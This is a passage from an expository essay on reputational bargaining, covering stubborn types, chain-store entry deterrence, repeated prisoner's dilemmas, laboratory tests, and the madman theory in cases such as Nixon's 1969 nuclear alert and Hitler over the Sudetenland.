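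*One-sided uncertainty and delay in reputational bargaining* (Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, 2015) considers a case in which Anna does not know whether Ben is patient or impatient. If Anna discounts at 10 percent per period, and Ben at 10 percent when patient or 30 percent when impatient, she would get about half from a Ben she knew to be patient and about three quarters from one she knew to be impatient. When irrational types are rare and state fixed demands at the start, the two sides agree almost immediately and Anna gets only half, even if Ben is probably impatient.

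Adding irrational types who wait before making their first demand lets a strategic Ben stay silent without revealing that he is strategic. A patient Ben loses less by waiting, so he stays silent to set himself apart from an impatient one. This brings back substantial delay, even though irrational types are still rare. Anna often does better than before, because an early demand now suggests that Ben is impatient.

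### Stubborn people who choose their demands

The irrational types in these models demand a fixed share, whether or not the demand serves them well. Sanktjohanser (2025), in *Optimally Stubborn*, considers people who choose their demand strategically but, like the irrational types, can never retreat from it. One of her examples is Theresa May, the British prime minister who set public "red lines" for leaving the European Union and would have suffered serious political damage at home if she had crossed them.

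Sanktjohanser also keeps the chance of stubbornness fixed, at 10 percent in her worked example, instead of letting it shrink to zero. Players of both types demand either a third of the prize or four fifths, and stubborn players choose four fifths more often (77 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for flexible players). If both demand a third, they agree at once. If one demands a third and the other four fifths, the one demanding four fifths gives way immediately about 72 percent of the time. If both demand four fifths, they enter a war of attrition in which a flexible player can expect only a fifth. This happens in about 40 percent of meetings, going by her figures. Overall, a flexible player expects about 37 percent of the prize.

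This is only one of many equilibria. When stubbornness is rare, two identical players may lose anything from nothing to everything. If a player makes an unexpected demand, the other may conclude that the player is flexible, and fear of this can sustain almost any pattern of demands. When nearly everyone is stubborn, players either agree immediately or wait so long that they get almost nothing. So when stubborn players can choose which demand to insist on, making them rarer does not reliably remove delay.

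Sanktjohanser supports studying larger doubts by citing research on eBay, where a significant share of price negotiations end in disagreement after a delay. In Abreu and Gul's model with one demand per side, negotiations fail permanently with probability z², where z is the probability that a given side will never give way. A failure rate of 10 percent would therefore require z to be about 32 percent. But some of the eBay negotiations may have failed because no price suited both people.

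### Walking away or calling in a mediator

So far a bargainer could only hold out or give in. Fanning and Wolitzky explain that Compte and Jehiel added the option of leaving for a fixed payoff. Suppose that the irrational types demand $60 and that each side can leave at any time with $45. If a strategic Ben becomes convinced that Anna is irrational, he leaves, because $45 is better than the $40 she would let him have. A strategic Anna therefore gains nothing by seeming irrational, and the two sides agree immediately on an even split.

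The argument fails if some irrational types make milder demands. If Anna can imitate someone who demands $52, Ben gets $48 by giving in and has no reason to leave.

Bargaining can also be wasteful without delay, because buyers leave. *Outside Options, Reputations, and the Partial Success of the Coase Conjecture* (Econometrica, 2026) studies a buyer whose valuation and alternatives are private. When many kinds of buyer and commitment are possible and commitment is rare, the buyer immediately either accepts the seller's price or leaves. Some buyers leave even though a sale would have benefited both sides.

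In another model of Fanning's, a mediator asks each side in private whether it would accept an even split. This helps two strategic sides only if the mediator sometimes stays silent when both have said yes. If the mediator always announced such an agreement, a side that had accepted would know from silence that its opponent had refused. It would conclude that the opponent was irrational and give in, so a strategic opponent would gain by refusing. Occasional silence after both accept reduces that gain, but it also leaves some strategic pairs in deadlock.

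### Ultimatums and the threat of war

A side that cannot get its way by waiting may try to force a decision. *Reputational Bargaining with External Resolution Opportunities* (Ekmekci and Zhang, 2024) adds the possibility of resolution by a court, an arbitrator or a war to Abreu and Gul's model. Each side is either "justified", meaning it never accepts less than its demand, or "unjustified", meaning it is strategic. A justified side wins against an unjustified one in court or in war.

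In the main version, only Anna can force an outside decision. If she is justified, she gets opportunities to do so at random times and always uses them to issue an ultimatum. If she is unjustified, she can bluff with an ultimatum at any time. Ben must respond to any ultimatum by accepting her terms or letting the outside process decide.

Suppose the process always rules against an unjustified Anna, and that taking part costs Ben 30 percent of the amount in dispute. Ben is indifferent between accepting and resisting when 30 percent of ultimatums are bluffs, and in equilibrium Anna bluffs just often enough to keep the share at 30 percent. She stops bluffing once Ben's reputation is high enough. If an ultimatum costs her 40 percent of the amount in dispute, this happens when Ben is 60 percent likely to be justified, because a bluff would then work less than 40 percent of the time. From then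 on only a justified Anna issues ultimatums, so an unjustified Ben accepts them.

The option to go to court can hurt Anna. If she could have gone to court and hasn't, Ben takes that as a sign of weakness. Ekmekci and Zhang find that the option can help an unjustified Anna only if her initial reputation is neither very low nor very high. When justified sides are very rare, it never helps. Suppose that both sides discount at 10 percent per period and that justified types exist for nearly every demand. Anna gets about $50 of the $100 without the option, but only about $25 if a justified Anna would get opportunities to go to court at a rate of 0.3 per period.

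Ekmekci and Zhang suggest that threatening war may therefore make it harder for a country to win concessions. They also treat a defence alliance as a promise by Ben to resist every ultimatum. The promise deters bluffers, which helps Ben if his reputation is low. But it also commits him to fighting opponents who aren't bluffing, so it can lead to more wars.

These results describe a strong, determined opponent better than a madman. In Ekmekci and Zhang's model, a justified country never gives way and also wins against a strategic one, but an irrational leader may refuse every compromise and still lose the war.

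Ramos-Mercado's *Reasons for Peace* models conflicts in which both sides know who is stronger, but either may be an "obstinate" combatant who demands everything, for instance out of a desire for revenge. A weak country then has a reason to fight a much stronger one, because bearing heavy losses may persuade its enemy that it will never stop. He estimates that in about a quarter of wars, one side had at least ten times the military capacity of the other, which is hard to explain if wars start because each side overestimates its strength.

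The model also predicts that ceasefires prolong wars, because a pause in fighting makes it easier to hold out and so slows concessions. In data on wars since the 1820s, Ramos-Mercado finds that negotiations held during a pause in major battles tend to precede more fighting. But this may be only because mediators are drawn to the wars that are hardest to end. He tries to separate cause from effect by using changes in population and industrial capacity that the combatants could not easily control. This helps less than it might, because population and industry can also affect how long a country can fight.

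### Do people imitate stubborn opponents?

Embrey, Frechette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, tested Abreu and Gul's model in the laboratory. Two participants stated their demands at the same time. If the demands were incompatible, each could only wait or concede. In some sessions, participants did not know whether they faced another person or a computer that always insisted on the same demand. In control sessions, every opponent was a person.

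Participants chose the computer's demand more often when their counterpart might mistake them for the computer. This is the best evidence in this literature that people will imitate an irrational type, because the experimenters controlled which irrational type existed. Some participants may have copied the number only because it had become familiar, but Embrey and colleagues consider the behaviour qualitatively consistent with the theory.

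Other results fit the model less well. Fanning and Wolitzky note that many participants still asked for an even split, and that disputes lasted longer than predicted. Embrey and colleagues also found signs of "complementary" types, who ask only for what a stubborn opponent would leave them. An evolutionary model by Dilip Abreu and Rajiv Sethi had predicted such types. In that model, if a population contains a type that demands 60 percent, it must also contain one that demands 40 percent, because otherwise an even greedier type could enter and prosper.

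Myerson's result has some experimental support too. Fanning and Kloosterman (2022), in *An experimental test of the Coase conjecture*, let one participant keep proposing divisions until the other accepted. When both are patient and the responder may be someone who refuses anything less than half, the theory predicts an almost immediate even split. The results were close to this prediction, whereas proposers usually keep more for themselves in games with a single take-it-or-leave-it offer.

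Fairness probably matters here because people use it to judge which demands others may be stubborn about. In a 1979 experiment by Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf, which Fanning and Wolitzky also discuss, pairs divided the chances of winning a prize. When the prize was the same for both, they always split the chances equally. When it was worth three times as much to one, agreements clustered around two divisions, equal chances and equal expected winnings. Many pairs settled only just before the deadline, and some never did. Small changes in their demands did not lead to immediate surrender, although in Abreu and Gul's model any such change reveals that the bargainer is strategic.

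A later experiment added an outside option to Embrey and colleagues' design. Participants imitated the computer's aggressive demands less often, as Compte and Jehiel's theory predicts. But they took the outside option too often, and the pairs wasted as much as before.

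## Reputation over many encounters, and when doubt keeps the peace

The bargainers in Abreu and Gul's model divide one prize and never meet again. Governments and firms usually face a series of disputes, and how they handle one may affect what their next opponent expects. *The chain store paradox* (Selten, 1978) described a case in which rational players should ignore this effect.

Suppose a chain store has branches in 20 towns. In each town, one after another, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop, having seen what happened in the earlier towns. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, use payoffs like these:

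| In each town | Chain's payoff | Rival's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Rival stays out | 2 | 0 |
| Rival enters, chain shares the market | 0 | 0.5 |
| Rival enters, chain starts a price war | −1 | −0.5 |

The chain would like to fight the first few rivals to scare off the rest. But in the last town it has no later rivals to scare off, so it shares the market, and the rival, expecting this, enters. In the 19th town, the chain knows that the last rival will enter whatever happens, so a price war would cost it 1 and deter nobody. It shares again. The same reasoning applies to the 18th town, and so on back to the first. This reasoning from the last move to the first is called backward induction, and it predicts that all 20 rivals enter and the chain never fights.

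Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, asks what the 101st of 1,000 rivals should do if the chain has fought the first 100. By backward induction, that rival should enter because the chain won't fight, but this prediction has just failed 100 times. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, trace the problem to the assumption that the chain's rationality is common knowledge, under which nothing the chain does can change anyone's forecast.

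Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, suggested that players should put a probability on each later move and choose accordingly. A rival who thinks that past price wars make another one likely would then stay out of the market. Kreps and Wilson objected that this leaves the analyst to make up the rivals' expectations, which they wanted to derive from a small doubt about the chain store.

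### A doubt of one in a thousand

The chain's rivals think there is a small chance that it enjoys price wars. Strictly, such a chain is rational and has unusual tastes, but Milgrom and Roberts get the same pattern with a chain that follows a fixed rule of fighting every entrant. A rival that enters gains 0.5 if the chain shares the market and loses 0.5 if the chain fights, so a rival stays out whenever it thinks the chance of a price war is above 1/2.

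In the last town, only an irrational chain fights, so the rival stays out only if its doubt about the chain's rationality is above 1/2. In the town before, a strategic chain may also fight, to frighten the last rival. It fights just often enough that a price war raises the last rival's doubt to exactly 1/2, which leaves that rival undecided about entering. The strategic attacker in Acharya and Grillo's simple game leaves its opponent undecided in the same way.

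By Bayes' rule, a price war must then be twice as likely as an irrational chain. A doubt above 1/4 therefore makes the chance of a price war greater than 1/2, which keeps the second-to-last rival out. One town earlier, a price war only has to raise the doubt to 1/4, so it can be four times as likely as an irrational chain, and a doubt above 1/8 is enough. Each additional town halves the doubt required. With n towns left, the rival stays out if

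doubt > (1/2)ⁿ.

For ten towns the threshold is 1 in 1,024, so a doubt of 1 in 1,000 keeps out every rival until only nine towns remain. A chain with 100 branches therefore keeps 91 of its markets to itself without fighting.

The ninth rival from the end enters, expecting a roughly 26 percent chance of a price war. A war would raise the rivals' doubt that the chain is strategic from 0.1 to 0.4 percent, and each later war would at least double it. If the chain ever shares a market, everyone knows that it is strategic, and all the remaining rivals enter.

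With these payoffs there are about 0.4 price wars on average, whether the chain has 20 branches or 2,000. If the chain's rationality were common knowledge, there would be none, because it would never resist. So the doubt prevents challenges but adds an occasional price war near the end. The doubt also moves most of the gains from the rivals to the chain. In Acharya and Grillo's model, by contrast, a strategic attacker gains nothing from a small doubt, because it has only one opponent to frighten.

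Milgrom and Roberts calculate how many entrants would test a firm that always fights. If every entrant could earn at least three quarters as much elsewhere as it would by entering unopposed, at most 4 would enter when the doubt is one in a thousand, 9 when it is one in a million, and 14 when it is one in a billion. Such doubts are hard to rule out because, as Milgrom and Roberts point out, a firm may have bound itself to fight, may have a stake in a larger contest that outsiders can't see, or may have several managers who want different things.

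They also show that a threat can work between two parties who both know it is a bluff. In their example, a firm faces two possible entrants in turn. The first knows that the firm is not a predator, and the firm thinks the second is equally likely to know this or not. Fighting the first entrant would cost the firm 0.2. If the second entrant is uninformed, the fight would keep it out, which is worth 1 to the firm. Fighting therefore gains the firm an average of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so the firm would fight, and the first entrant stays away. The threat works even though the firm and the first entrant have common knowledge of the firm's true payoffs, because the firm would be fighting to deter the second entrant.

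### When the challenger has a reputation too

So far, only the chain could deter its opponents. Kreps and Wilson also consider a single rival who can enter repeatedly and who may be irrational, entering even when a price war is certain. The contest then becomes a war of attrition like Abreu and Gul's.

Kreps and Wilson solve a version in which the two sides can fight or give way at any moment. With the payoffs above, the sides are evenly matched when the doubt about the chain equals the square of the doubt about the rival, for example 1 percent for the chain and 10 percent for the rival. The chain needs less doubt because it gains twice as much from winning as it loses by fighting, while the rival's gain and loss are equal.

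Suppose there is a 1 percent doubt about whether the chain is strategic. If the rival is certainly strategic, it stays out and there is no price war. If there is also a 1 percent doubt about the rival, a price war breaks out 10 percent of the time. If the doubt about the rival is 10 percent, a price war always breaks out, and on Kreps and Wilson's equations it lasts for about 40 percent of the relationship on average. A strategic chain and a strategic rival then both expect to gain nothing, because the cost of fighting cancels out whatever they might win.

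This requires both sides to gain from their reputations in later encounters. If the chain meets a different rival in each town, a rival who pretends to be fearless pays for the price war while later rivals get the benefit. Kreps and Wilson find that in this case a weak first rival nearly always stays out, which reveals its type.

### Cooperating with someone who may return the favour

An irrational type does not have to be aggressive. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) studies a partner who may be irrationally fair.

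In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1.5 and the cooperator loses 0.5. Defecting is better for each player whatever the other does. If Anna and Ben play a known number of rounds and their rationality is common knowledge, backward induction again starts from the last round and implies that they defect in every round.

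Now suppose Anna thinks there is a 1 percent chance that Ben can only play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying her previous move. If a strategic Ben defects after she has cooperated, he proves that he is strategic. By backward induction, both players then defect in every remaining round, so he gets at most 1.5 in this round and nothing afterwards.

He can do much better by continuing to copy her. Anna can always cooperate until he defects. With n rounds left, this earns her n points if he is the tit-for-tat type and loses her at most 0.5 if he is not, so her average payoff must be at least about 0.01n − 0.5. Because Ben copies her moves, his total stays within 2 points of hers. With 600 rounds left, these limits guarantee him at least 2.48 from copying her, compared with at most 1.5 from defecting, so he copies her.

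Kreps and colleagues prove that the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit that doesn't depend on the length of the game. If we also exclude equilibria that are worse for both players than some other equilibrium, nobody defects while more than 503 rounds remain in this example. At a doubt of 1 in 1,000, the threshold is about 5,000 rounds, whereas the chain store's reputation lasted until nine towns from the end. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because Kreps and colleagues say their limit is loose, and in practice cooperation might last almost to the end.

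Doubt about what the other side knows can also sustain cooperation. Suppose Anna knows that Ben is strategic, but he isn't sure that she knows. He plays tit-for-tat, hoping to deceive her, and she acts as if he had succeeded, because she also gains from the cooperation. In Chadefaux's model, a country that secretly knew its opponent was weak refused the opponent's demand, and the result was war. Anna has similar secret knowledge, but she does better by keeping quiet than by using it.

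Whether doubt sustains cooperation depends on the kind of doubt, though. Suppose Anna suspects only that Ben gets extra pleasure from cooperating with a cooperator, and Ben is certain of her payoffs. She defects in the last round whatever she believes about him, so cooperation breaks down from there backward, as before. If both have this doubt, cooperation becomes possible, but only if each expects the other to cooperate, and there are also equilibria without cooperation.

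Things other than doubt about rationality can stop the backward induction. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough to make cooperation possible.

### What a patient player can be sure of

These results depend on a particular irrational type. Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, prove a result that holds whatever other types the opponents consider possible. A long-lived player meets a series of opponents, each of whom cares only about the current round. If the opponents give any positive probability to a type that always takes the action the long-lived player would most like to commit to, then the long-lived player, if sufficiently patient, gets almost as much as if it could commit.

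The proof limits how often rivals can be surprised. Suppose a strategic chain fights every entrant. A rival enters only if it thinks the chance of a price war is at most 1/2, so when the chain fights, the probability that it is the always-fighting type at least doubles. A probability that starts at 1 in 1,000 can double at most nine times without exceeding 1, so at most nine rivals ever enter, even if rivals also imagine dozens of other strange types.

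Manea (2016), in *Reputation*, writes the guarantee as

average payoff ≥ dᵏ × (commitment payoff) + (1 − dᵏ) × (worst payoff),

where k is the maximum number of surprises and d is the value today of one point in the next round. For the chain, the commitment payoff is 2, the worst payoff is −1 and k is 9. If d is 0.9, it can be sure of only 0.16 per round. At 0.99 it can be sure of 1.74, and at 0.999 of 1.97.

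The chain only has to convince others that it will fight the next entrant, not that it is irrational. A leader who feigns madness usually tries to achieve more than this, which is probably harder.

The guarantee weakens when the opponent also has a long future. Wolitzky explains that such an opponent may hold out despite years of firmness, because it fears that the other side will behave differently once it gives in. The opponent has never given in, so past behaviour offers no evidence about what would follow. Wolitzky reports an extreme example in which two players each get 1 if both choose option B and 0 otherwise. Even though each has a small chance of being committed to B, there is an equilibrium in which both get almost nothing if they are patient enough and that chance is small enough.

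### An irrational type for almost every outcome

Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, show that when both players are long-lived, the equilibrium depends heavily on which irrational type the model includes. Almost any outcome that gives each of two players more than the other could force them down to can be an equilibrium in a long enough game with a suitable irrational type, even if that type is extremely unlikely.

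In one version of the prisoner's dilemma above, each player has a 1 percent chance of being an odd type that cooperates for three rounds, defects in the fourth, and repeats this pattern. If anyone departs from the pattern, this type defects forever. Two strategic players can then follow the pattern until roughly the last 270 rounds. Each averages 0.75 a round instead of the 1 they would get by cooperating every round, and both defect every fourth round although neither wants to. A player who cooperated when the pattern called for defection would reveal that he was rational, and the other would stop cooperating.

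Kreps and Wilson had already suspected that an analyst could get any result by choosing the right doubt about a player's rationality, and that game theory gives no help with the choice. Fudenberg and Maskin reply that an equilibrium can still be judged by how plausible its irrational type is. Many people might follow a simple rule like tit-for-tat, while a compulsion to fight every fourth round seems far-fetched. This defence is reasonable, but it rests mainly on evidence about what people actually suspect.

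### Reputations that wear out

A player can also lose a valuable reputation. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003) examines what happens when others see only unreliable signs of what the player has done.

Suppose a government makes a new agreement each year with a different partner. The partner decides whether to trust it, and the government decides whether to keep its word. A government that keeps its word to a trusting partner gets 2, and one that cheats a trusting partner gets 3. If the partner doesn't trust it, the government gets 0 for keeping its word and 1 for cheating. Later partners see only an inspector's report, which is clean 90 percent of the time if the government kept its word and 50 percent of the time if it cheated.

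If everyone knows the government is strategic, their formula gives it an average payoff of at most 1.75. By Fudenberg and Levine's reasoning, a very patient government can expect nearly 2 if there is even a slight chance that it is a type that always keeps its word.

But the reputation does not last. Once partners are 99 percent sure that the government always keeps its word, one bad report lowers their confidence only to about 95 percent, even if they think a strategic government would certainly have cheated. They would still trust it, so the government loses almost nothing by cheating now and then, and it does. The evidence builds up, and in the end partners almost certainly learn that the government is strategic. Cripps and colleagues prove that this happens in every equilibrium, as long as the government would not choose to keep its word in a single encounter.

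This is consistent with the earlier result, which concerns the average payoff calculated from the start. A patient government does well for a long time before it loses its reputation.

If partners could see whether the government had cheated, a single lapse would expose it, so it would have reason not to cheat and could keep its reputation indefinitely. A reputation for fighting openly should therefore last longer than one for honouring promises that outsiders can't check. Wolitzky describes two other ways reputations can survive. One is a small chance in each period that someone new takes over, as when a country changes leaders, so observers never become sure whom they are dealing with. The other is that opponents can see only the last few years, so a player may build up trust, exploit it, and then start again.

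### When it is better to give way

The chain-store models seem to support a common argument against appeasement, that a state that gives way once will face more challenges. Even in these models, the argument holds only if the chain cares enough about future rounds. With the payoffs above, Kreps and Wilson find that a strategic chain shares the market with the first entrant if it values the next round at less than a third of the present one.

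The political scientist Daniel Treisman made a broader objection in *Rational Appeasement* (2004). A chain store in these models can fight in every town because one price war does not make the next one harder, but a state has a limited army and treasury. If it fights the first challenger, it may be too weak to deter the second. Conceding to one rival can therefore be the only way to hold off the others. Treisman found that when the costs of fighting are high, every equilibrium involves appeasement. He contrasted imperial Britain, which appeased some rivals successfully, with Spain under Philip IV, which tried to build a reputation by fighting and failed.

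Even if Treisman is right, an observer who sees a state give way may conclude that it is weak. But the observer may instead conclude that the state is saving its strength for something it cares about more, and in that case the concession is poor evidence of how it would respond elsewhere.

### Changing what players believe about each other

In experiments, a fair number of people cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, so a player who suspects that a stranger might cooperate without a selfish reason is often right. It is harder to show that strategic players take advantage of this suspicion.

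Andreoni and Miller (1993), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested this by varying both the chance to build a reputation and the beliefs about the opponent. Some participants kept the same partner for ten rounds, and others changed partners every round. In a third group, participants had a 50 percent chance of facing a computer that played tit-for-tat, and in a fourth this chance was close to zero. Participants cooperated more when they kept the same partner, and most of all when there was a 50 percent chance that the partner was the computer. Andreoni and Miller concluded that the results strongly supported the reputation model. The experimenters set the probability of the irrational type, so this is better evidence for the model than cooperation alone, which could also come from kindness.

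In 1994, Yun Joo Jung, John Kagel and Dan Levin ran a version of the chain-store game in which payoffs made fighting worthwhile for some players in the chain's role but not for others. Once they had some experience, players for whom fighting was costly usually fought early entrants anyway, and gave way more often near the end. Kreps and Wilson had predicted this pattern, although the players did not match the predicted rates closely.

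Two studies of chess players used the Centipede game, in which two players take turns to pass or stop and both do better if they keep passing. *Field Centipedes* (Palacios-Huerta and Volij, 2009) found that 69 percent of chess players stopped at the first move, as backward induction requires, and that every grandmaster did. In a laboratory, students playing against other students stopped at the first move about 3 percent of the time. When students knew they were facing a chess player, the figure rose to about 30 percent.

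The students had not become better at backward induction, so the change must have come mostly from what they believed about their opponents. The change also cost them money, since a pair that stops at once earns far less than a pair that keeps passing. The grandmasters had the most reason to be sure of each other's rationality, and they gave up the most money.

Steven Levitt, John List and Sally Sadoff (2011) got a very different result in *Checkmate*. Their chess players almost never stopped at the first move of the Centipede, although many of them reasoned backwards correctly in another game. In that game, two players take turns adding numbers, and the one who reaches 100 wins. A player's best move there doesn't depend on trusting the opponent's reasoning. So a chess player who passes in the Centipede may understand the game but expect the other player to pass too. The two studies leave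 unclear how often experts treat each other as fully rational, and neither gives reason to think that skill at backward induction is enough to make people act on it.

### Why fear needs less time than hope

Doubt about rationality can lead to cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but it led to war in the first-strike game, partly because the players suspect different kinds of irrational behaviour. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who thinks the other may reciprocate cooperation has a reason to be patient, while a player in the first-strike game who thinks the other may attack has a reason to strike first.

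In the first-strike game, a small doubt could be decisive in a single encounter. A 1 percent chance that the opponent plays tit-for-tat, by contrast, matters only if there are many later rounds in which the opponent might return a favour, because in a single round defecting gives a better result against any opponent. There are no later rounds if a successful first strike leaves the other side unable to respond, so hope of reciprocity can do more to keep the peace in a long series of small disputes, such as border incidents or trade quarrels, than in a nuclear crisis.

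When the suspected type is aggressive, doubt can still keep challengers away if they lose little by staying away and have no reputation of their own to defend. A small state deciding whether to provoke a large one may be in this position. Two great powers that expect to face each other for decades are closer to Kreps and Wilson's chain store and the rival it meets repeatedly. Each has a reason to show that it won't give way first, and in the model, raising the doubt about the weaker side from 1 percent to 10 percent makes a fight certain.

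## The madman theory and whether it has worked

In Acharya and Grillo's model, a rational leader can sometimes get a better settlement by acting mad, if others already seriously doubt his rationality. Many people have expected feigned madness to work better than that. Niccolò Machiavelli wrote in 1517 that it is sometimes "a very wise thing to simulate madness". In *Revisiting the Madman Theory*, the political scientist McManus credits Daniel Ellsberg with the first full account of how it could work. Ellsberg gave a public lecture called "The Political Uses of Madness" in Boston in March 1959.

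Ellsberg imagined a blackmailer who threatens another state with war unless it gives in. If war would ruin them both, a sane blackmailer wouldn't start one, and the victim knows this. But suppose the victim would lose 1 by giving in and 1,000 in a war. If there is a 1 percent chance that the blackmailer is mad enough to attack, refusing means an average loss of 10, so the victim does better to give in.

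Ellsberg saw two ways to create such a chance. The blackmailer can seem unpredictable, so that his victim thinks him "at least 1% likely to do anything". Or he can seem consistent but with strange values, such as not minding war or accepting nothing less than total victory. Game theorists would call only the unpredictable blackmailer irrational. Thomas Schelling argued similarly that mental patients and an anarchist could make others obey them by threatening suicide, because people believed the threats.

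Richard Nixon gave the idea its name. His chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, wrote in a 1978 memoir that Nixon wanted the North Vietnamese to believe he "might do anything to stop the war". Nixon's aides would let slip that he was obsessed with communism, that nobody could restrain him when he was angry, and that he had his hand on the nuclear button. Nixon expected that North Vietnam's leader, Ho Chi Minh, would then be in Paris within two days, begging for peace. Ellsberg did not think Nixon had got the idea from him. He told McManus that he had meant the lecture as a warning about how America's enemies might behave, not as advice for American presidents.

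### The nuclear alert of October 1969

Haldeman's memoir appeared about ten years after the conversation it describes, but documents from 1969 show Nixon making similar threats. *Nixon's Nuclear Ploy* (Burr and Kimball 2002) reproduces a selection of these documents. In August, Nixon told the president of Romania, who had contacts in Hanoi, that the North Vietnamese were making a grave mistake if they thought they could outwait him. On 27 September, Nixon telephoned his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, by arrangement during Kissinger's meeting with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, because he wanted Dobrynin to hear that the train had left the station.

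Nixon then ordered a worldwide military alert, which the National Security Archive (2023), a research institute in Washington, dates to 13–30 October. The armed forces put nuclear bombers on higher alert, sent as many missile submarines to sea as they could, and observed radio silence. Near the end, the air force ordered bombers carrying nuclear weapons to fly circuits over eastern Alaska. The White House wanted Soviet intelligence to notice the alert without becoming alarmed, and it wanted to hide the alert from the American public and allied governments. Planners rejected extra reconnaissance flights near the Soviet border because the flights might cause an incident. The alert stayed secret until 1983.

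The best evidence of the 1969 nuclear alert's purpose is Haldeman's diary entry for 17 October, which records Kissinger's remark that the alert was meant "to try to jar Soviets + NVN", meaning North Vietnam. Burr and Kimball conclude that Nixon hoped a worried Moscow would press Hanoi to be more cooperative in the Paris peace talks. State Department historians with full access to the classified record found no definitive explanation, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* (2011). They suggested, as a second possibility, that Nixon wanted to deter a Soviet nuclear strike on China. Intelligence reports at the time indicated that Soviet leaders were considering an attack on Chinese nuclear facilities.

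General Earle Wheeler, the highest-ranking American officer, complained in November that he could hardly measure the operation's success when he didn't know its objectives. Seitz and Talmadge write in *Why Trump's Madman Act Doesn't Work* (2025) that Moscow eventually detected the alert but could not tell what it meant, and may have taken it as a warning about China. On 27 October the CIA reported no sign of acute Soviet concern. Kissinger had hoped that a request by Dobrynin to see Nixon meant a breakthrough on Vietnam, but none came.

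Nobody has traced any concession to Nixon's October 1969 nuclear alert. The United States kept fighting until January 1973, and North Vietnam conquered the South two years later. Sagan and Suri, in *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, judge the operation dangerous as well as ineffective.

The alert, though, is a poor test of Ellsberg's argument. Nixon's aides had planned to spread the word that nobody could control him, but Moscow saw careful military exercises that the Pentagon had designed to avoid causing alarm. A Soviet official who noticed them had little reason to conclude that the president had gone mad.

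### Why a madman has to promise peace

Even a convincing madman may fail if his target doubts that giving in will bring peace. Schelling observed that "one more step and I shoot" deters someone only if it also implies that stopping will keep him safe.

Suppose that giving in costs a country 20 and war costs it 100. Let d be the chance of war if it defies the madman, and s the chance of war if it gives in. Defiance then costs 100d on average, and giving in costs 20 + 100s, so the country gives in only if

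d − s > 0.2.

If acting mad raises the chance that a leader will carry out his threat against a country that resists from 10 to 50 percent, and the country faces no such risk if it gives in, the act works. If the act also raises the risk after giving in to 35 percent, the country does better to resist, even though it finds the threat far more believable than before, because giving in would reduce the risk by only 15 percentage points.

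The unpredictable blackmailer in Ellsberg's lecture faces this difficulty. If he is 1 percent likely to do anything, he is presumably also 1 percent likely to attack a country that has met his demand. His victim would then lose 1 by giving in and be no safer. He therefore needs to convince countries that he is unpredictable only towards those that defy him.

A leader who wants to seem mad also has to be believed, and Seitz and Talmadge think this is hard because reputations form early in a leader's time in office. A leader who has already backed away from a step with serious consequences has shown that he weighs them. McManus reports that the political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann examined nuclear threats by Nixon, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev and the leaders of North Korea, and found that none of these leaders persuaded their opponents that they were mad enough to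 carry out the threats.

### Mad about one issue or about everything

McManus argues that asking whether madness helps is too simple, because people call leaders mad for different reasons. She sorts reputations for madness in two ways. The first is whether opponents think the leader weighs consequences but has extreme preferences, or sometimes acts without weighing consequences at all. The second is whether they expect this all the time, or only on certain issues or when he is provoked.

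| What opponents believe | On one issue, or when provoked | On every issue, at any time |
|---|---|---|
| He calculates, but from extreme preferences | Helpful (Hitler over the Sudetenland, 1938) | Harmful (Saddam Hussein before the 2003 war) |
| He sometimes acts without calculating | Potentially helpful (Khrushchev over Berlin, 1958–59) | Harmful (Muammar Gaddafi against the Reagan administration) |

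Her predictions follow from how each reputation affects d and s. A leader obsessed with one province will almost certainly fight for it, so d is close to 1. He has no reason to attack a country that lets him have it, so s is close to 0. For a leader who loses his temper when defied, s is also low, but d depends on his mood, and a determined opponent may take the risk. A leader with extreme preferences about everything will soon make another demand, so his opponents may prefer to fight before he grows stronger. When a leader attacks on a whim, the danger depends so little on what others do that they have no reason to obey him.

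In 1938 Hitler demanded the Sudetenland, the part of Czechoslovakia where ethnic Germans lived. The British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, complained in early September that the fate of hundreds of millions depended on a man who was "half mad". After meeting Hitler, he told his cabinet he had seen "no signs of insanity". McManus reconciles the two remarks by arguing that British officials thought Hitler calculated well enough but cared so much about the Sudetenland that he would certainly go to war for it. They also hoped he wanted nothing else. Hitler had assured Chamberlain that this was his last territorial ambition in Europe and that he had no wish to rule people who weren't German. Britain and France agreed to let Germany take the Sudetenland.

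Six months later Hitler occupied Prague. Britain then promised to defend Poland, and declared war when he invaded it. British leaders still believed Hitler's threats in 1939, but they no longer believed that concessions would satisfy him. This change fits McManus's theory well, though Britain was also better armed by then. The case is weaker support for the madman strategy, because Hitler's extreme preferences were real and he had to feign moderation about the rest of Europe.

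The Berlin crisis shows that the same reputation can affect two opponents differently. In November 1958 Khrushchev threatened to sign a treaty with East Germany that would end American, British and French military access to West Berlin within six months. American experts thought he regarded war as too destructive to risk on purpose. But he drank heavily and lost his temper. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles had warned in 1956 that Khrushchev, unlike earlier Soviet leaders, could act without calculating the consequences. The British foreign secretary compared him to Hitler.

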